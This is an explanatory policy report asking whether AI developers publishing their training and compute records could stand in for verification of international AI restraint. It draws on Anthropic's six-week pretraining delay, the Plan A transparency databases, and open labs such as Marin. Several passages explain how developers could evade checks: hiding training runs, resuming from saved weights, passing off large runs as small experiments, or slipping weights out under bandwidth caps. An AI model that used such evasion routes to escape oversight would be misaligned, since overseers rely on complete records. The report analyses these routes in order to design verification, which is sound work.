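# Can voluntary radical transparency by AI developers replace verification of international AI restraint?

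## What restraint, verification and publication by default mean

International AI restraint is an arrangement in which states or companies promise to delay, limit or forgo some AI development, such as a very large training run. Each party needs a way to know whether the others are keeping the promise. In arms control, the parties have usually used a verification regime, a set of agreed rules and tools for checking each other without relying on trust. Under voluntary radical transparency, AI developers would instead choose to publish their research and computing records by default, withholding something only for a stated reason. If enough developers did so, outsiders might be able to see whether the promise is being kept without inspectors or monitoring devices.

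The question became practical on July 28, 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison soon put the figure at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The think tank IFP finds "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

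The signatories turned to government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wanted stronger domestic transparency first, but added in a statement that thezvi reprints that "transparency alone won't solve an international race."

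The US government's main response so far relies on voluntary commitments by the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to apply four layers of control to their most advanced models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The four layers concern safety controls, not the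 speed of development, and the auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so a foreign government would learn little from them about whether an American lab was restraining its development.

### Training, compute and secrets

The AI models at issue are very large sets of learned numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs them. Developers produce the weights by training, in which algorithms process text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model performs well. A shorter round of fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. All these stages use compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers train and run frontier models on specialized chips in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)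 sets the threshold for "large-scale" use at thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

Compute is central to verifying AI restraint because it is the only physical ingredient. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge it much easier to govern than data or algorithms. Chips are harder to conceal than a model's weights, which fit in a small file that anyone with a copy can run. But a limit on compute doesn't reliably limit capability, because better algorithms may get more from the same number of operations next year. Developers can also split one training run across several data centers, as Google has done with its Gemini models, so a large run may not look large at any one site.

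Weights and algorithms are also what developers least want to give away. Baker and colleagues describe them as the core intellectual property of the AI labs, because possessing them directly gives an economic advantage and perhaps, in time, a strategic one. They consider a list of the data centers a company owns much less sensitive, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Publishing everything would therefore give competitors the records most useful to them, which are also the best evidence of what a training run produced.

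### How arms control verification works

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It helps detect and deter violations, and it gives an honest party a regular, official way to demonstrate its honesty. A flow of information is only one part of verification. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

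Verification starts with the treaty's text, which defines the objects and activities that count. Governments then monitor these, much of it with "national technical means", meaning satellites, radars and electronic surveillance that a country operates from outside the other's territory and would operate even without a treaty. Since the 1980s, nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have added data exchanges, in which each side declares what it has, and on-site inspections, in which the other side's officials check in person. In the first 11 months of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. American teams carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russian teams carried out 17 in the United States.

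Analysts compare all this material and try to resolve the inconsistencies. Political leaders then decide whether any remaining inconsistencies amount to a violation and how to respond. The Congressional Research Service treats this decision as more a matter of judgment than of technique. No international agency made it for the superpowers. Each side judged compliance for itself and raised its doubts in a joint consultative body, according to UNIDIR (2019), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

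US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," as quoted by Harack and colleagues. In the past, American governments have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. That standard sets conditions on both size and time. The size condition is partly political. When the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published a study of verification by Krass in 1985, it noted that disputes over how much checking is enough often conceal disputes over whether arms control is desirable at all. For AI, the time condition may be harder to meet. If a frontier training run takes a few months, honest records published a year later come too late for anyone to act on them.

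National technical means also reveal less about AI than they did about missiles. A satellite can photograph a data center and its power lines, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably observe each other's computations, and that verifying compliance with rules on AI development therefore requires the cooperation of the party being checked. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a California research institute that favors halting frontier development, lists what states would need to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do.

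Proposals for learning these things range from security features in chips to interviews with staff. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often make up for missing technology. Verification experts therefore already accept some substitutes, but this one puts an independent person in the building, whereas a publication policy lets the developer choose what outsiders see.

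### Correctness and completeness

Baker and colleagues base their account of AI verification on the distinction between correctness and completeness. What a party declares or publishes is correct if all of it is true, and complete if it includes everything the party should have declared or published. A verifier establishes correctness by confirming that a declared training run happened as described and that the resulting model complies with the rules. To establish completeness, it has to rule out undeclared work in the data centers it knows about, and then the existence of data centers it does not know about.

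Accurate publication can still fall far short of verification. Suppose a developer reports owning 100,000 chips and publishes logs that account for 90 percent of the chips' time over a year. Even if every line is correct, the missing tenth equals 10,000 chips running all year, which is well within Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use. The chips may have been idle during the missing time, the logging may have been careless, or the developer may have been building a model it promised not to build. The logs alone are not enough to tell which, and the calculation assumes that 100,000 is the true number of chips.

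Completeness is harder to prove because it is a negative claim. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues observe, but it will struggle to prove that no team in the country is doing a certain kind of work. Chips are finite, so the more of them a state can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be, unless the state has also been making chips in secret.

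Good evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another. Baker and colleagues reason that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, since a rational cheater will cheat where detection is least likely. A developer could publish flawless records of every project it admits to, and the chance of discovering a covert project in an unlisted data center would barely increase.

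### What publishing by default is, and what it is not

Voluntary radical transparency means that a developer makes its records public without being required to. Several more familiar kinds of disclosure are either compulsory or limited to certain recipients, or they release something other than the records.

Reporting required by law is not voluntary transparency. According to CGTN (2026), the European Union's AI Act imposes transparency requirements and, for the most powerful models, requires safety testing and incident reporting. A law of this kind can punish omissions, which a company's own policy cannot do. However, it applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction, and the reports may go only to a regulator. IFP's advice to US policymakers treats voluntary and required disclosure separately, recommending both that companies publicly share information about the automation of AI research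 and that Congress pass transparency legislation.

Developers can disclose information voluntarily without making it public. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which the government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and developers choose whether to participate (Newsday, 2026). Three months later, the signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) were still asking the White House to publish the framework itself. Outside auditors and embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, may also learn a great deal, but other governments then have to trust them.

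Releasing model weights is the form of publication most easily confused with openness about research. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test what it does, but the weights do not reveal how much compute went into the model, which experiments came before it, or whether the developer has a stronger model in reserve. Release also makes the model's capabilities permanently available, which a restraint agreement might be meant to prevent.

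Most research on AI verification favors confidentiality over publication. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, presents new tools as a way to make governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Baker and colleagues want declarations to be confidential, with technology that lets a verifier test a model without obtaining a copy. Publishing by default means accepting that exposure and doing without the special technology. In arms control terms, it is closest to a confidence-building measure, an exchange of information or access meant to lower suspicion, such as the observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. Harack and colleagues say that such measures can accompany verification but are not themselves designed to be verifiable.

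### Three meanings of "substitute"

Someone who says that transparency could substitute for verification may mean full replacement, with published records and no inspectors or monitoring devices. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century are a partial precedent. Harack and colleagues note that these agreements included no cooperative verification because governments thought it impossible to hide a naval buildup. Full replacement would require AI development to become about as visible as a battleship under construction. The records would have to be correct, complete and published early enough to act on. Harack and colleagues expect states to want a high degree of certainty before they accept a major agreement, given the strategic value of AI.

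A more modest claim is that publication could replace part of verification. Published records might establish what happened in the training runs a developer acknowledges, while inspectors count chips and intelligence agencies look for hidden sites. The test is whether publication makes some other check unnecessary, or at least cheaper, without opening a gap in verification. Baker and colleagues rank open-source information low, as a "less robust" supplement to their six main layers of verification. But they were assessing open sources in general, and a developer's full research archive would contain far more than is usually public, so their ranking does not settle whether publication could replace other checks.

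Preparing for verification is the least demanding role that published records could play. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which leaves some years without such a regime. Publication during that time could show negotiators what ordinary training runs look like and get developers used to keeping records that an inspector could later use. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, and public records could inform those talks. A publication policy might do all this well and still fail to replace verification, so success in the preparatory role should not count as evidence for the stronger claims.

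### Company promises and state promises

How far any of these roles can extend depends on who made the promise. Companies can bind themselves, individually or jointly. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging the frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, though not as a replacement for government action. But even a candid company cannot vouch for its government's secret work, because an intelligence service may be training models on its own chips without the company's knowledge. Harack and colleagues expect verification to be dramatically harder in military and intelligence settings than in civilian ones.

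Unlike developers, a government can constrain every private developer on its territory as part of an agreement, as Baker and colleagues point out, including those who would never have volunteered. The AI Futures Project's proposal for total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier AI research visible to the public, therefore relies on a US-China agreement rather than developers' goodwill. A government can also make promises about programs that have no public records. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Even if every commercial lab in both countries opened its archives, outsiders would not know whether the two militaries were keeping that promise.

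## Stating a promise of restraint so that records can test it

Published records can show that a developer kept a promise only if the promise is specific enough to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models gain capabilities. That sentence gives no starting speed, target or date, so even someone with access to all of Anthropic's files could not check whether the company had kept to it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more specifically, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Outsiders could test a promise in that form once it specified the level, the dates and the jurisdiction.

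### Four kinds of claim

Most promises of restraint amount to one or more of four claims: that an event took place, that it took place before or after some date, that a total stayed under a cap, or that nothing of a given kind happened anywhere.

The easiest claim to prove is that an event happened. If a developer says it gave an outside evaluator access to a model, one authentic record of that access is enough. But some claims that sound like single events also depend on what else the company was doing. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A log of a training run stopping would confirm that there was a pause, but outsiders would need to know what OpenAI's other chips were running to tell how many other runs continued, or whether engineers soon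 restarted the same run on different chips.

Records can prove that a developer had finished something by a certain date more easily than they can prove that it had not yet started. A single file with a trustworthy timestamp is enough to show that the file existed by then. Logs from January show that a training run was under way in January, but the run could have started in November. Even a log of the run's first hour can mislead, because training can begin from weights that an earlier run produced. A developer could train through December, save the weights, and begin a "new" run from them in January. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know what the chips did in the preceding weeks, or at least to see that the January run began from random numbers, as a fresh model does.

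Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement that would restrict the scale of AI training, and a company could make a similar promise about its total compute over a year. Suppose the cap is 100 units and the company publishes training runs that add up to 60. The true total is at least 60, but it could be 160. Published runs can therefore prove that a company broke the cap, but they can't prove on their own that it stayed below. Proving that requires either a complete ledger of the company's computing or an upper bound on its capacity. For example, if all its chips running constantly at full speed could have done only 90 units of work in the year, the company must have stayed below the cap, provided the chip count is complete.

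The draft agreement would also restrict dangerous AI research. Claiming that a ban on a kind of research was followed means claiming that no such research happened anywhere. This is the hardest claim to support with records, because it depends entirely on the records being complete. One authentic record of a forbidden project would refute it, but confirming it requires accounting for every site, person and chip that could have been involved, for the whole period. Capacity limits help less here, because some research needs few chips.

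A narrower promise is easier to check. "No such experiments at these three sites in December" is still a negative claim, but an outsider would have a finite list of places to look. A narrower promise is also easier to evade, since the developer can move the work to a fourth site.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described several steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026; main passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic had "recently decided" that it needed a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with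 its progress by January, according to ABC News (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay applies to pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research and development, so smaller-scale research continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026).

Amodei also announced a waiting period, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its wording in full. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities," Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period may get longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

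| Part of the announcement | Records that would confirm it | Records that would refute it | What outsiders can see in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | A plan with a November start date, written before the decision to delay; logs covering all large groups of chips from November until the run starts | A log, bill or set of saved weights from a large pretraining run in November or December; an older plan that already had a January start | Amodei's statement |
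| Smaller research continues | Dated logs of a few small experiments | An order stopping all experiments; or, if "smaller" is a limit, one experiment on the scale of a frontier pretraining run | Amodei's statement, and any new research that Anthropic publishes |
| New frontier models wait 14 days before use in capabilities research | The time at which training ended; a complete record of who used the model, and for what, over the next 14 days | One capabilities project that used the model during those days | The wording of the promise, but not when any 14-day period starts |

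Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers would notice no difference if Anthropic were secretly training at full speed, because the delay concerns an unreleased model and the current ones stay on sale. Satellite photographs and the power consumption of its data centers wouldn't settle the matter either.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders can check this because a general release is public. But a company can train a model without releasing it, so keeping the release pause is no evidence about pretraining. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees out of its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which would be fairly easy to confirm with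 so many witnesses. The move makes a secret training run somewhat less likely, though the remaining staff could still carry one out.

A developer could most easily disguise a violation under the exception for smaller research. Developers commonly train a series of small models to predict how a large one will turn out. If one of these uses a tenth of the compute planned for the final model, it could be called either an experiment or an early start. The passage announcing the delay sets no threshold, so two people could read the same complete logs and disagree about which it was.

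Three terms in the 14-day wait need definitions. The promise needs to define which models advance the frontier, and by what test. It also needs to define when training ends, because developers keep adjusting a model after pretraining. Read literally, the promise doesn't cover unfinished versions that researchers use during training. Finally, the ban depends on the aim of the research. An engineer who asks the new model to speed up software may be helping a safety team, a capabilities team or both, and the usage log may look the same in each case.

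An insider could answer many of these questions. A few weeks before the essay, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year, ABC News reports. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that without such evaluators the public will find it difficult to trust what AI companies say about their safety. His view is a reason to doubt that his announcement is enough by itself.

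### What the delay is measured from

Measuring a delay requires both the planned date and the actual one. Outsiders may eventually learn when the run started, but they know the planned date only from the essay that announced the delay. News coverage from before November 30 does not appear to give a planned date. The documents for Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 might give one, or might include a computing schedule that implies one. Unless they do, the public has no independent date from which to measure the delay.

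Amodei named two months but no exact dates, so the delay could be anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). "At least six weeks" excludes the shorter end of that range, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure. For example, if the run starts on January 1, the claim is true only if Anthropic had planned to start by November 20.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing." Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Its December logs would then match its promise, and only an earlier plan could show that it had given up nothing. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the delay as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. That seems reasonable if the company were secretly running the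 job it said it had postponed, but much less so if it had merely presented its normal schedule as a delay, since employees might see nothing to report.

A useful baseline would have to predate the decision to delay. It might be an internal training schedule from October, a reservation of chips or a paper for the board. Anthropic could show such a document to an evaluator without publishing it. But training plans slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software, and an old schedule shows only that the start moved. Minutes of the decision would be better evidence of why it moved. A developer that expected credit for delays could also schedule a run for November, knowing that the run couldn't start before January, and then announce that it was holding back.

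Deutscher reports that hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If each company measures its delay from a private plan, neither can tell how much the other has conceded.

A developer can avoid the baseline problem by promising a date instead of a delay. "No pretraining run above this size before January 12" is true or false regardless of what the developer had planned. The developer can then no longer prove that it sacrificed anything, but a rival deciding whether to hold back too would probably find it more useful to know what the developer is doing than what it would have done.

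### Keeping a promise and making a difference

Even if Anthropic published everything and proved the delay to the day, the delay might have changed very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland points out that Anthropic is not stopping its research and development. Presumably the researchers will use the time to find better methods, and the January run will benefit from them.

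The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic's wait is so far only an experiment, but if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by a median of about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland describes these longer estimates as highly uncertain, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

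Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate, since six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over another and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates more roughly that the waits would add up to only 84 days, even if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and no progress happens during the waits. His objection assumes that Anthropic will keep its promise, and it can't be tested with logs because it concerns what would have happened otherwise.

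How long a promise delays dangerous capabilities also determines how closely it should be checked. If skipping a six-week delay brings those capabilities only a few days sooner, the violation would hardly count as militarily significant under the old American standard for arms control. A promise that delayed them by years would be far more tempting to break, and its wording would have to be much less open to dispute.

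### A template for a testable promise

In a June 2026 blog post, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the post as requiring a credible pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The delay announced in November has a loosely stated trigger, the need for higher standards. It ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, which makes Anthropic the adjudicator as well.

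For records to be useful, a promise must also specify what they should cover. The template below has six entries, each filled in with an invented example for a six-week delay. The compute threshold is only an illustration.

| Entry | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What it will not do, including near equivalents | Pretrain a new model, or continue pretraining from saved weights |
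| Threshold | The size at which the promise applies, and how to count it | More than 10^26 FLOP per model, adding together all runs that build on one another |
| Sites | Every place the promise covers | All data centers where the company owns or rents chips, listed by name with the number of chips |
| Period | Exact first and last days | December 1, 2026 to January 11, 2027, inclusive |
| Exceptions | What remains allowed | Experiments below the threshold; fine-tuning of models named in advance |
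| Records due | What it will publish, and when | December 1: the list of sites and chips. Every Monday from December 7: computing totals for each site. January 18: full logs, with an explanation of any gaps |

The due dates let outsiders notice when a record is missing. If the totals for one site did not appear on December 14, outsiders would know to ask about them that day, four weeks before the promise expired. If the developer had promised only to publish its logs eventually, outsiders could not tell whether it was hiding something or was just slow.

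## Choosing what to publish: current proposals and practice

A developer that has made a testable promise still has to choose which records to release. Proposals range from making nearly all AI research public to sharing only finished models with rival labs. A few small developers already publish almost everything they do.

### Total research transparency

*AI 2040*, a long scenario from the AI Futures Project, makes the most far-reaching proposal. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040 and make all AI research public. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed at its launch on July 9 that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. They call the recommended policies Plan A. Any transparency scheme in Plan A must let the two governments check each other without relying on trust, keep model weights safe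 from foreign intelligence services, and leave the public able to use frontier models. Kokotajlo and colleagues favor total research transparency among the schemes they think could meet these requirements.

The plan divides data centers into two kinds. Inference data centers run approved models for customers. They accept any request, but only verified model outputs can leave. R&D data centers train new models, run experiments, and host the AIs that help with AI research. Tech companies would still own and operate the R&D data centers, with several companies sharing each campus.

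Each R&D data center sorts its information into three databases. The opaque internal database holds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes), and some of the training data and settings. No human, including company staff, can view it directly. The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning, but only people physically inside the security boundary can use it directly. The transparent public database is open to everyone and contains a copy of whatever enters or leaves the data center, including the commands of the company's researchers.

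An internal record enters the public database when somebody requests it. For example, a professor in Brazil could have an AI search the internal database and write a short report on a line of research, and everyone else could then read the report. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the data center to run their own experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

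Outgoing data could not exceed about 1 megabyte per second, and users would bid for shares of that bandwidth in a continuous auction. The cap is meant to protect model weights. At most 86.4 gigabytes could leave in a day, so a model with 500 billion weights, which fills a terabyte at two bytes per weight, would take about 11.6 days to steal even if the thief won every auction. The cap would barely slow the release of code or written findings, because a megabyte holds about a million characters of text. But it would only delay a theft. A thief could copy out a 100-gigabyte model in about 28 hours, and could try to disguise weights as ordinary research results.

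Outsiders could believe these databases because auditors from two rival governments, the United States and China, would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company's data center logs its activities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would first have to track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect. Total research transparency therefore relies on verification rather than replacing it. Without the auditors, a company could run a forbidden experiment on machines that kept no log, and readers of the public database would see nothing wrong.

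The public would still make cheating harder. According to the plan, a cheater can outwit a small, overstretched team of auditors more easily than the public, whose analyses nobody can predict. In the Congressional Research Service's breakdown of verification, publication would strengthen the analysis, while the two governments would still do the monitoring.

### The more guarded alternatives

The authors compare total research transparency with three other schemes, and estimate how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

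| Scheme | Who sees the research | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, except for weights, some data and a few other secrets | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; the public gets reports that both governments have approved and may have redacted | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site and may not leave or send information out | About 14% |
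| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | No estimate, since there are no new algorithms |

The authors, who are not security experts, call these estimates very rough and say they would welcome forecasts from people who are. The first figure is below 100 percent because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay in the opaque database. The second is far above zero because researchers who go home in the evening can remember an algorithm. If the estimates are about right, publishing adds 20 percentage points to what would have leaked anyway under filtered transparency. Confining the researchers would make a bigger difference of 33 points, but few would accept it.

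Plan A chooses the leakiest scheme because it is more concerned with bad regulation than with covert projects. It argues that governments will regulate AI better if outside experts can examine the evidence, so that officials don't have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate. Catching violations is a secondary benefit. An agreement that only limits the amount of training might not need public algorithms. According to Plan A, governments could enforce the shutdown with compute declarations and physical inspections, without giving anyone digital access to the other side's computers.

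### Cotra's case for openness

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) favors openness partly because of her experience at METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had to assess AI companies without it. METR had just completed a report on the risk that humans lose control of AI, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but it couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail."

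Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material. Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that many new considerations came up once the redactions were complete and the group could talk to more people. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

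With total research transparency, outsiders wouldn't have to know in advance which facts would matter. Cotra also thinks that checking compliance would become almost trivial, because anyone could look. Rules would not need to define every edge case so carefully, since experts at rival companies could object as soon as a project violated a rule's spirit. This might have helped with Anthropic's delay, which allows smaller research without saying how small, because experts could have argued about each experiment as it happened. But experts can only object to work that appears in the records. In Plan A, reading the records is enough to check compliance because auditors have already made sure that they include nearly all the work.

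Cotra calls total transparency a very tall order. It would require governments to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States to sacrifice much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system of third-party auditing instead. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that talk of verifying "pacing commitments" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Publication would then have to come first, to prepare for verification by letting outsiders work out what companies should promise. Even an incomplete archive could serve that purpose.

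### Sharing models instead of records

Internal model transparency, another proposal from 2026, would disclose much less. Once a lab started using a new model internally, it would have to let researchers at other labs use the model too. Those researchers would query the model as customers do, without receiving its weights or learning how the lab made it.

The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic builds an excellent coding model and uses it to develop a better scientific model than Google's. If Google's researchers could use the same coding model, they could combine it with whatever Google does better, such as collecting scientific data. Being first to automate research would then be less of an advantage. The requirement could begin as a law covering only American labs and later become part of a deal with China.

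According to the proposal, such a deal would be comparatively easy to verify, because the United States would only have to confirm that the models available to researchers inside a Chinese lab were also available to American labs. Confirming this would be difficult, because a lab could give its rivals a degraded copy, for example one allowed less time to reason, and the proposal does not yet explain how to prevent that. The rivals would see only the answers, so they would need access to the original to prove that their copy was worse. A lab could also share its second-best model without degrading it and keep its best one secret. Ruling this out would require proving that no better model exists anywhere in the lab.

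The proposal also doesn't settle which labs would take part, or how to stop them from charging rivals absurd prices. Its author concedes that it would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping lagging labs catch up. That is a serious drawback for an agreement meant to slow progress down.

### Developers that already publish by default

Marin, which Stanford researchers started in 2024, is the closest existing example of voluntary radical transparency. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole scientific process behind a model. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit. In August 2026 they began training a model with 535 billion parameters. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) calls this the largest open and live training run in history. Pretraining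 was due to finish on December 1.

Anyone can follow the run on a live dashboard. The team documented the model's architecture, data and expected performance on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Marin also provides weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and its infrastructure code. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the team publishes its failed experiments as well as its successes. The researcher Gonzalo Benegas told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet Our Team*, that Open Athena can share knowledge even faster than academia because it doesn't wait for peer review. However, explanations may be published later than the records. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, wrote that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a smaller Marin model, was public at its release in October, but the full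 technical report was due in November.

One feature of Marin's records that would be useful to someone checking a promise of restraint is that the team predicts its results in public. Early in the current run, it forecast the final score on a standard benchmark from runs 300 times smaller. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier run with 129 billion parameters landed within 1 percent of its published prediction. A match like this makes it more believable that the developer used the compute and methods it declared, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run. A mismatch would also be ambiguous, because the team intends to improve the model as it trains and treats the forecast as a lower bound.

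The other feature is the record of preparatory work. Before the main run, the team trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, and used them to find and fix an instability. Huxiu puts their compute at about 1 percent of the final run's. Negotiators could use figures like this to decide where research ends and a forbidden training run begins. One small lab's practice is a weak basis for a rule, but frontier developers haven't published comparable figures for their own runs.

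Marin's small scale is the main reason for caution. Its current run should use about 2.7×10^24 FLOP over around three months on 792 chips (11 systems of 72). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, 185 times as much. The gap with Anthropic may be narrower. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company said its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, at most 37 times Marin's total. By either comparison, the largest training run that anyone has conducted in public is small. It doesn't meet Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, which starts at thousands of chips, so an agreement to limit frontier training might not cover it. Feuer also estimates that Marin's Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models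 of similar size.

Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, publishes similar records, but it releases them with its finished Olmo models instead of during training. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and dataset needed to create or change them. Ai2 made an improved version the next month by continuing one stage of training for 21 days on 224 chips. Its newest models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five of them, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with modest computing resources.

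Outside researchers often get only a model's final weights, as Ai2 points out. Releasing only the weights is nearly the opposite of total research transparency, which would publish the research and secure the weights. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. With only the weights, they could have measured the model's score but couldn't have traced the inflation to the data. An agreement to limit capabilities would depend on test scores, so it would need this kind of check.

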